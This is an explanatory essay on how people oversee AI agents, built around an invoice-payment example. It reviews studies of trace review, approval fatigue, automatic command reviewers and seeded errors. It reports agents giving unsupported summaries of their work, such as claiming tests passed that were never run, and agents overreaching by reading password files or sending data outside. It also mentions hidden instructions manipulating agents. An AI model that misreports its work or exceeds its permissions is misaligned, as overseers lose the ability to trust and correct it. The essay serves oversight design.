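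In one of the documentation's examples, a buyer asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The agent can easily set limits on quantity and price, but none of the standard limits can express "close to the main stage". The agent could list every acceptable ticket by its identification number, if it knew the numbers before the sale. Otherwise, two seats at the back for $990 could pass every check. The buyer's best chance to prevent this is to notice, when approving the limits, that none of them mentions the stage.

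The agent drafts the limits itself, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the buyer wants. The documentation also assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from manipulating an agent. Manipulation could therefore still lead to a poor purchase, and the limits only cap the damage.

AP2 permits an arrangement in which the company that provides the agent signs on the buyer's behalf, instead of the buyer signing with their own key. The merchant then has to trust that company to have shown the buyer the right information and obtained consent.

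A mandate would guarantee that the amount the office manager approved went to the approved supplier, even if the invoice included two chairs too many. AP2 also started with card payments, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition.

The protocol is still changing. Google announced it in September 2025, and PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* uses the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate". Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says that version 0.2 added purchases made while the buyer is absent. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance announced in April 2026 that a working group would use AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable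 Intent to develop specifications for payments by agents. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define what a buyer has authorised and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks do not normally exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback.

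## Checking finished work from the agent's record

When the agent has prepared all 40 transfers, the office manager has to judge several hundred steps that nobody watched. The agent hands back a record with four parts:

| Part of the record | In the invoice run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 40 transfers ready for approval, and an empty list of exceptions | It gives no reasons |
| Summary | "All 40 invoices match their orders, and every delivery is confirmed" | The agent wrote it, and it leaves out most of the work |
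| Steps and reasons | Every search, file and click | It is long, and most of it has no bearing on the answer |
| Screenshots | Pictures of invoices, orders and payment forms | The important detail may be further down the page |

The agent's summary is the part people are most likely to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared programming agents' final reports with software logs of what the agents did in 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

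Some of the agents' claims were unsupported, which is a bigger problem than omissions, since every summary leaves things out. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log shows that it only searched for text in the test files and never ran a test. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project when it hadn't. We can't tell from the study how common such claims are, because the program that judged them often disagreed with the researchers and rated the agents too favourably.

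The reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The measure compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that those reports were false. But the finding gives the manager a reason to be careful, because if the plan was to look up a delivery record for every invoice and the agent skipped some, the summary may read as if it had looked up all of them.

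The full trace includes too much. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces of agents that had used the web to answer a question or complete a task. The average trace had about 12 steps, only three of which contained anything a person would need to check the result. The rest mostly involved scrolling, loading home pages and running unsuccessful searches. At that rate, a 400-step invoice run would have about 100 useful steps scattered through it.

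### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether people can find errors in such a record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, whose record contains all four parts.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. These are the results for the attempts that finished:

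| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price |

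The aquarium task concerned two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

> saving = 4 × price of one day's tickets − price of the annual passes

Suppose, using invented prices, that an adult ticket costs $35, the five-year-old's costs $25, the two-year-old gets in free, and the passes cost $250. A day costs the two adults and their children $95, so over four days the passes save them 4 × $95 − $250 = $130. In six of the attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. If it guessed $15 instead of $25, it would calculate a saving of $90. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the $10 error in the ticket price, repeated over four days, would make the answer $40 too low.

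Only three participants noticed the guess, and none of them got to the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. If residents paid $5 less for each of the three tickets, the saving in this example would fall from $130 to $70. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

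The agent seems to have assumed whatever the website made easiest. It consistently treated the family as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, and as residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. An agent filling in payment forms might also accept the default currency or payment date without mentioning it.

### When people change their minds about what is correct

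The aquarium's prices also varied from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices. All three approaches were reasonable, so the task had no single right answer until the family decided when it would visit.

Other participants changed their requirements once they saw a result. Some added dishes to the order after seeing the menu, and others wanted the recipes in a different format. One got five of the six tuna recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

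When the manager changes a rule while checking payments, it can be hard to tell whether the new rule is better or just an excuse to stop checking. If they decide to accept an invoice for a part delivery, they should write that down as a new rule and apply it to all 40 invoices. Otherwise they may pay one supplier for a part delivery and refuse another, depending on how late in the day they check each invoice.

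### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In the second study, participants looked at tasks the agent had already finished and decided whether the answer was correct. Each person used three new displays, with the original trace still available beside them:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- The **citation** display was a short text explaining the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots.
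- The **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, marked as met or not, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In one of the flowchart tasks, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. Its answer missed three of the four correct hikes and included one that didn't qualify. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up the reviews for each hike, as a careful person would, but not whether it read them correctly.

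Some participants also accepted an answer because every claim had a screenshot, though they had not looked at all the screenshots. The specification made it easier to see what the agent had failed to find, but some people found it confusing without an account of what the agent did. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

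The ranking of the three displays is weak evidence. The accuracy figures for wrong answers come from only 23 judgements per display (9, 12 and 15 correct). Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. One of those wrong answers was that there were no suitable gyms near a park in Manhattan, which many people would doubt. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

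### Faster checks and more confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks across the two interfaces.

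| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The study doesn't give the counts in the second and third rows, but they follow from its averages. By these counts, the catch rate was 54% with both interfaces, and the small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from two false refusals that people made with the ordinary trace.

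The new interface saved time, but its effect on people's confidence could do more harm than that saving is worth. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a manager could have used that doubt to decide what to recheck. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure of both.

The green ticks are one likely reason. The researchers made the annotations by hand, based on the agent's reasoning, so the interface showed a tick if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met. Generating the annotations automatically could add further mistakes.

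With only 12 participants, the time saved on catching errors could be due to chance, and even the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from no effect. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which people in a hurry at work would be less likely to do. This may have hidden an advantage of the new interface.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a different design. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the few web pages that an answer depends on and opens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any mistakes they found.

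| | Links and trace | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time per successful check | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 61% | 68% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving is clear, but the difference in accuracy is only two answers out of 28 and could easily be chance. People using HANSEL also searched less themselves. They completed half of their successful checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 when they had only links and the trace. Staying in the tool is efficient as long as it has picked the right pages, but in a separate test it missed 14% of the pages that mattered.

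A better display can make a trace easier to understand. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about traces from programming agents faster and more accurately with a redesigned display than with the agents' standard logs. But some of the questions asked people to locate an error, so they already knew there was one, while the manager has to check the trace without knowing that.

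### When explanations help people find errors

These results fit a theory about why people accept wrong answers from AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, much like the calculation for a single check. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

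Five experiments with 731 people tested the theory. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI gave them suggestions that were right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation of the suggested route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

- A highlighted route made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone. It made no clear difference in small and medium ones.
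- Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them through the maze takes about as much work as solving it.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

The highlighted route works because it contains everything needed to check the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. An agent's trace usually leaves out something needed to check its answer. Someone could read every step of the aquarium task and still not know the youth price, because the agent never found it.

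This may be why Magentic-UI's new interface saved time without raising the share of errors people caught. It made the agent's own evidence quicker to check, but didn't help people check facts missing from that evidence.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that a good display can help people a lot when they check work that contains all the facts. They asked 125 people to find planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. People were right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 81–86% of the time with interactive versions of the same solutions, which they also checked slightly faster.

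The best version in the maths study was a diagram, although the flowchart had done worst in the Magentic-UI study. This is probably because the diagrams contained different things. The maths diagram showed each number and how it led to the next, so people could check every link. The flowchart showed actions, and a person can't check an action such as "read the reviews" without reading the reviews. Participants in the maths study could also easily come to expect errors, since 450 of the 500 solutions in its collection contained one.

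When people can't check an answer themselves, explanations mostly make them more trusting. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to very hard science and maths problems. Adding the AI's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, but people still accepted 54% of the wrong ones, the same as with no explanation. Showing arguments both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47%. With 25 people per group, this is only a promising idea to test further.

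Links to outside sources give people something to check. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at how often people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong:

| What people saw with the AI's wrong answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17% |
| Nothing else | 22% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% |
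| Sources only | 32% |

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. People corrected the AI's mistake 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more sources. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant, which isn't guaranteed for an agent's sources.

### A procedure for the invoice run

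The manager can use these findings to review the 40 prepared transfers before any money moves. Each of the four steps below has some support from the studies, but no study tested the whole procedure.

Suppose one of the two wrong invoices is the bill for 12 chairs, and the other is for printer cartridges that never arrived. The agent found no warehouse record for the cartridges, so it treated the supplier's "your order has shipped" email as confirmation of delivery.

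**1. Check the requirements against the sources.** The manager should compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and ignore the agent's statement that they match. A forty-row spreadsheet would make this quick if it showed the billed and ordered quantities side by side, with any difference in red. The manager would then easily spot that 12 chairs were billed but only 10 were ordered. The figures should come from the accounting system where possible, because an agent that misread the invoice would copy its mistake into the spreadsheet. Opening the invoice itself is worthwhile for the largest payments.

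This step misses unwritten requirements, such as that the goods arrive undamaged. It also misses errors in the sources, such as a delivery that a warehouse worker confirmed without counting the boxes.

The agent should list every assumption that affects a payment, with the invoices it applies to, for the manager to read. The manager might see "Shipping email accepted as proof of delivery: 1 invoice" and stop the payment for the cartridges. If an assumption affects the amount, the agent should also state what the amount would be under the alternative, as in "Used the price before the discount; with the discount, the bill would be $90 lower."

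The list contains only the assumptions that the agent, or a program reading its trace, identified. Some participants in the third Magentic-UI study worried about this when a list was very short. An assumption can also sound so natural that the manager reads it and agrees. For example, a shipping email can look like decent evidence if the manager forgets that the supplier sent it.

**3. Reviewers can look for what the agent did not find.** People are bad at noticing gaps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants detected few of the errors where part of the AI's reasoning was missing. Counting helps because it doesn't rely on the reviewer noticing a gap. If the spreadsheet shows 40 invoices, 40 orders and 39 warehouse records, the record of one delivery is missing, even if the agent did not list its assumption about the shipping email.

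The manager should also be suspicious of a conclusion with no source. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum and answered from "domain knowledge" rather than from any page it had visited. A display that lists the evidence for each answer would show none for this one.

Counting can't reveal an invoice that never reached the March folder, because nothing in the record refers to it. A complete count also doesn't mean the documents are right. The agent may have found 40 warehouse records but matched one to the wrong invoice.

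**4. Working out one item independently.** The manager picks one invoice and closes the agent's trace, because a sensible-looking trace could lead them to repeat the agent's mistake. They work out from the order and the delivery record how much the firm owes and to which account, and only then look at the agent's transfer.

Checking a single invoice is a good way to find errors that affect many payments, such as leaving out a discount. If the error affects half of the invoices, a random check has a 50% chance of finding it. If only two of the 40 are wrong, the chance is 5%, so this step can't replace the first three. The manager can improve the odds by choosing an invoice that depends on one of the agent's assumptions. They should also get the account number from somewhere other than the supplier file, for example by phoning the supplier on a number they already know. Otherwise, if the file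 is out of date, the manager will check the payment against the same wrong account number the agent used.

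## Keeping reviewers attentive over many approvals

The procedure for the invoice run protects the firm only if the manager follows it as carefully for the last payment as for the first, and does the same next month. This gets harder as the agent improves, because most checks then find nothing wrong. After 37 correct payments, checking the thirty-eighth feels like a waste of time.

### Why people stop checking a system that works

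Psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators who had little to do except watch for faults. They were expected to check that the machine was running the process properly, even though engineers had automated it because a machine could run it better than a person.

Bainbridge pointed to earlier vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers could probably also tick a box that says "I have read this request" without taking in the request.

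Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effect. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose system varied.

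However, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This matters for approval prompts because people use agents so that they can do something else. A manager who approves transfers while answering email is much like the people who had to steer and manage the fuel while monitoring.

In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. In the invoice job, a complacent manager doesn't open the invoice for the chairs. A manager with automation bias opens it, sees 12 chairs where the order has 10, and assumes the agent had a reason.

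Experts can follow an agent without realising how much it influenced them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) had 50 professional analysts study data with a programming agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The work involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each one, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

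The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not making mistakes, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. But the result is a reason to distrust what reviewers say about how independently they decide. Even if the manager can explain why a payment was right, the explanation may have come from the agent.

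### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to miss rare errors even when nobody has given them a suggestion, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

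The effect also occurs in breast cancer screening. In one study, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were part of their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test set where cancer was common.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises two likely reasons people miss rare targets. They need more evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who almost never sees a bad payment will probably refuse fewer good ones. This saves time on most days, which may be why the habit is so hard to break.

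The manager sees two wrong invoices in 40, or 5%, which isn't especially rare, but some kinds of error can be much rarer. If a fraudster sends the firm a fake account number once every three years, that is one invoice in 1,440, or about 0.07%. The manager may become good at spotting wrong quantities and still miss the fake account number, which could cost the firm far more.

Finding a knife in an X-ray is a different task from comparing two documents, so the percentages won't carry over. A spreadsheet that marks every mismatch in red leaves reviewers less to search for, which should reduce the problem for the kinds of error it checks.

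### What repetition does to warnings

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Approval prompts are especially likely to cause habituation because they look much the same whether the action is safe or dangerous.

Well before AI agents existed, research on phones and browsers found that people often pay little attention to permission requests and security warnings. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) found that only 17% of people paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins et al., 2018) followed people for several weeks and found that they heeded warnings less over time. The decline was smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

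Changing a prompt's appearance takes little work, but it makes software less predictable. It also can't help someone who notices the prompt but doesn't understand it, as seems to have been common with Android permissions.

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed described the same decline with agents. One read every request before approving it and found this "exhausting". Another said there was no way to go through them all. A third complained that clicking to approve every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and sometimes switched the prompts off.

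Switching them off is a common response. In their analysis of damaged files, Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 show how far this has gone among people who use Claude Code from the command line, where the agent works by typing commands to the computer:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written a standing rule that let some of these commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
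- Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming tool such as Python, which in practice is almost the same, because the agent can write a Python program to do whatever it likes.
- Some 62% had either switched off prompts altogether at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

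Someone who clicks "allow" for the thirtieth harmless Python program that day wants to stop being asked about harmless programs. A rule that automatically allows Python programs probably feels narrow to them, but it also allows harmful ones.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code. Its main evidence was an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a special test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

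Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

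| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer wrongly allowed, or about 5%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic reviewer alone.

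Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after at least 50 prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change. In the invoice job, a 17% catch rate would reduce the expected loss per batch from $800 to $664, and a 5% rate would reduce it to $760.

The decline fits the research on complacency and habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the research company decided when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap, some of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue.

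### Were the testers careless?

Approving a dangerous command in a test environment can be reasonable, for example if it would wipe a folder that nobody needs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

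Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful. They knew they were being evaluated, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. The gap is also large. To match the automatic reviewer, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as they did in the study.

A browser game suggests that people can recognise many dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players had to allow or block an agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands were threats. On average, players caught two thirds of the threats. They missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by opening a file of passwords.

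The players knew what they were looking for, and people who enjoy such a game may know more about security than most. The two sets of commands also differed. Still, the game's results make it less likely that the testers approved so many dangerous commands simply because they didn't understand them.

Players also failed to read evidence that was on the screen. The threat they missed most often was a command with a harmless name, "npm run analyze", which 65% of players approved. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the command also sent data to an outside address.

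Players' miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of each game. Wauters suggests fatigue may be one reason, but players were also running out of time, so they may have taken more risks to fit in extra commands.

Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automatic reviewer refused in this test. This matters because a reviewer who blocks everything has a catch rate of 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic concedes in the article that switching to the automatic reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

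The company ran the comparison to support a change to its own product, and it chose what to measure. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constant confirmations don't make people safe. But he noted that the automatic reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's separate claim that it had stopped attacks hidden in web pages and files.

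### What the figures from real use add

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 prompts in 1,000, so at least 29 of those refusals must have been for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to do the job differently. The approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous prompt was among the 30.

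The approval rate seems to have risen from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started making more sensible requests. The growing number of standing rules makes the rise harder to interpret, because these rules remove many routine prompts and should leave a riskier mix.

For its last comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model graded how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer.

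People chose how to run their sessions rather than being assigned at random. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where an agent can do more damage.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of manual or automatic sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of automatic ones, serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions would affect 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones, which would reverse the ranking. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

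### Fewer prompts

The most direct remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals. Suppose a program pays the 34 of 40 invoices that match their order, delivery record and supplier file, and sends the other six to the manager, including the two wrong ones, for the chairs and the cartridges. Errors are no longer rare among the invoices the manager sees, and there is more time to check each one. In Lijo's model, spending six minutes on an invoice catches 94% of errors, and spending two minutes catches 60%. Checking six invoices for six minutes each would take 36 minutes, while checking all 40 for two minutes each would take 80.

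However, nobody checks the payments that the program lets through. If it sends only half of the wrong payments to the manager, the overall catch rate falls to 47%, which is worse than the 60% from two-minute checks. To beat that, the program has to send the manager at least 64% of the wrong payments (60 ÷ 94).

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people with automatic review answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but approved no less of the overreach (46%, compared with 40% without it). The simulated day may have been too short for fatigue to matter, but the result suggests people need to use the time they save for better checks.

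People can also lose the skill to judge the few cases that still reach them. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who only monitors a process may become an inexperienced one, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The manager could likewise pay three or four invoices a month without the agent, which takes a little time but keeps them familiar with the orders and suppliers.

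### Answering before seeing the agent's answer

If people tend to go along with suggestions, software can ask for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. They compared three ways of making people think:

- People made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion.
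- People had to wait before the suggestion appeared.
- People saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than they were when simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But people disliked the designs, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may be least helpful to reviewers who click through prompts.

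People who form an opinion first may still change it. When the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial had already taken a side, the agent's lean still changed their switching rate by 53 percentage points. Switching was reasonable there, because both options were defensible. An invoice check has a right answer, so the software shouldn't leave the manager to decide whether a difference matters. If the manager reads the order and enters "10 chairs", but the agent has prepared a payment for 12, the software can hold the payment until someone explains the difference.

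Entering a quantity and an amount might take 45 seconds per invoice, or half an hour for the batch, which costs $15 at the manager's rate. The extra step would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate by two percentage points. That is a modest requirement for payments, but someone who approves hundreds of small commands a day would find the extra work intolerable. Reviewers also couldn't specify many commands in advance. For example, a developer can say which folder the agent should delete, but usually not which command it should use.

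### Delays and second chances

Keeping the "allow" button inactive for a few seconds stops reflexive clicks, but people may look at another window while they wait instead of reading the prompt. The time lost depends on how often prompts appear. A five-second delay on each of 40 transfers adds just over three minutes. For the practitioner who had to click every ten seconds, the same delay would take up about half of the working time.

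Letting people take back a decision may work better than making them wait. In laboratory searches for rare targets, people who could correct their last response caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had sometimes seen the target but answered too quickly. Software could hold each approved transfer for a minute and show an "undo" button. This adds almost no work for careful users, but it helps only with slips, and wouldn't help a manager who never opened the invoice.

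### Shorter sessions and more reviewers

Because attention declines within about half an hour, the manager could split the 80 minutes of checks into four sessions, or share them with colleagues. Studies of vigilance and flight simulation support this, but they didn't test rotation for approval prompts. However, a colleague who takes over at the twenty-first invoice doesn't know what the first 20 looked like, and could miss a duplicate that the manager would have recognised. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes prepared for a handover by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

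Another option is to have two people approve each payment. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, and the second set of checks reduces the expected loss from $320 to $128 at a cost of $40. But the second person may assume that the first has already checked, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If the second person catches only 14% of what the first one missed, the saving is about $45, which barely covers the cost. The two reviewers are more likely to catch different errors if each checks something different, such as the delivery and the account number, and neither sees the other's decision before deciding.

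### Practice with seeded errors

Software can make errors less rare by placing seeded errors among the real actions. A seeded error is a known bad action that has no effect if someone approves it. The swapped prompts in Anthropic's experiment worked this way. Seeded errors let reviewers practise finding errors and get immediate feedback on whether they succeeded. Employers can also use them to measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

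Laboratory experiments on visual search support the idea. People missed fewer rare targets when researchers added trials with known targets and told them afterwards whether they had been right. The benefit was larger when the practice target matched the real one more often, and it carried over only partly to other targets. Seeding invoices with wrong quantities would therefore do little to help the manager notice a fraudulent account number. The seeded errors should include rare, expensive ones, since people get the least practice finding those in ordinary work.

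Adding two seeded invoices to each batch would raise the share of bad payments from 5% (2 in 40) to about 10% (4 in 42). Checking them takes the manager another four minutes, worth $2, and someone has to invent convincing examples. The manager may also refuse more correct payments, because people who expect more errors raise more false alarms. Wauters' players, who had good reason to be suspicious, blocked one routine command for clearing old files 45% of the time.

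Bainbridge argued that a related idea, making the computer fail more often, would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system. Seeded errors, such as fake payments, avoid some of this loss of trust if the manager knows from the start that they exist and is told right after each decision whether the payment was fake. Without that feedback, a manager who catches one might think the agent is less reliable than it is and start checking every payment twice.

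## When the reviewer cannot judge what is being approved

Seeded errors can train the office manager to notice a wrong quantity, but they won't help with a payment that depends on a tax rule the manager has never heard of. Careful checking works only if the reviewer can determine the right answer from the available evidence, and for some approvals they can't.

### Four problems that attention does not solve

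| Why the reviewer cannot judge | Example | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is not visible | A prompt reads "Update supplier file" and doesn't mention that the update replaces 12 bank account numbers | The prompt would look the same if the action were harmful |
| The reviewer lacks the expertise | The agent wants to pay a foreign supplier without adding sales tax, and cites a rule | The manager can repeat the agent's reason but can't say what a wrong reason would look like |
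| There is too little time | A 60-page supplier contract arrives ten minutes before the deadline for signing it | The approval takes less time than reading the document would |
| Nobody can know yet | The agent recommends moving all orders to a cheaper supplier, which may or may not deliver on time next winter | Well-informed people with plenty of time still disagree |

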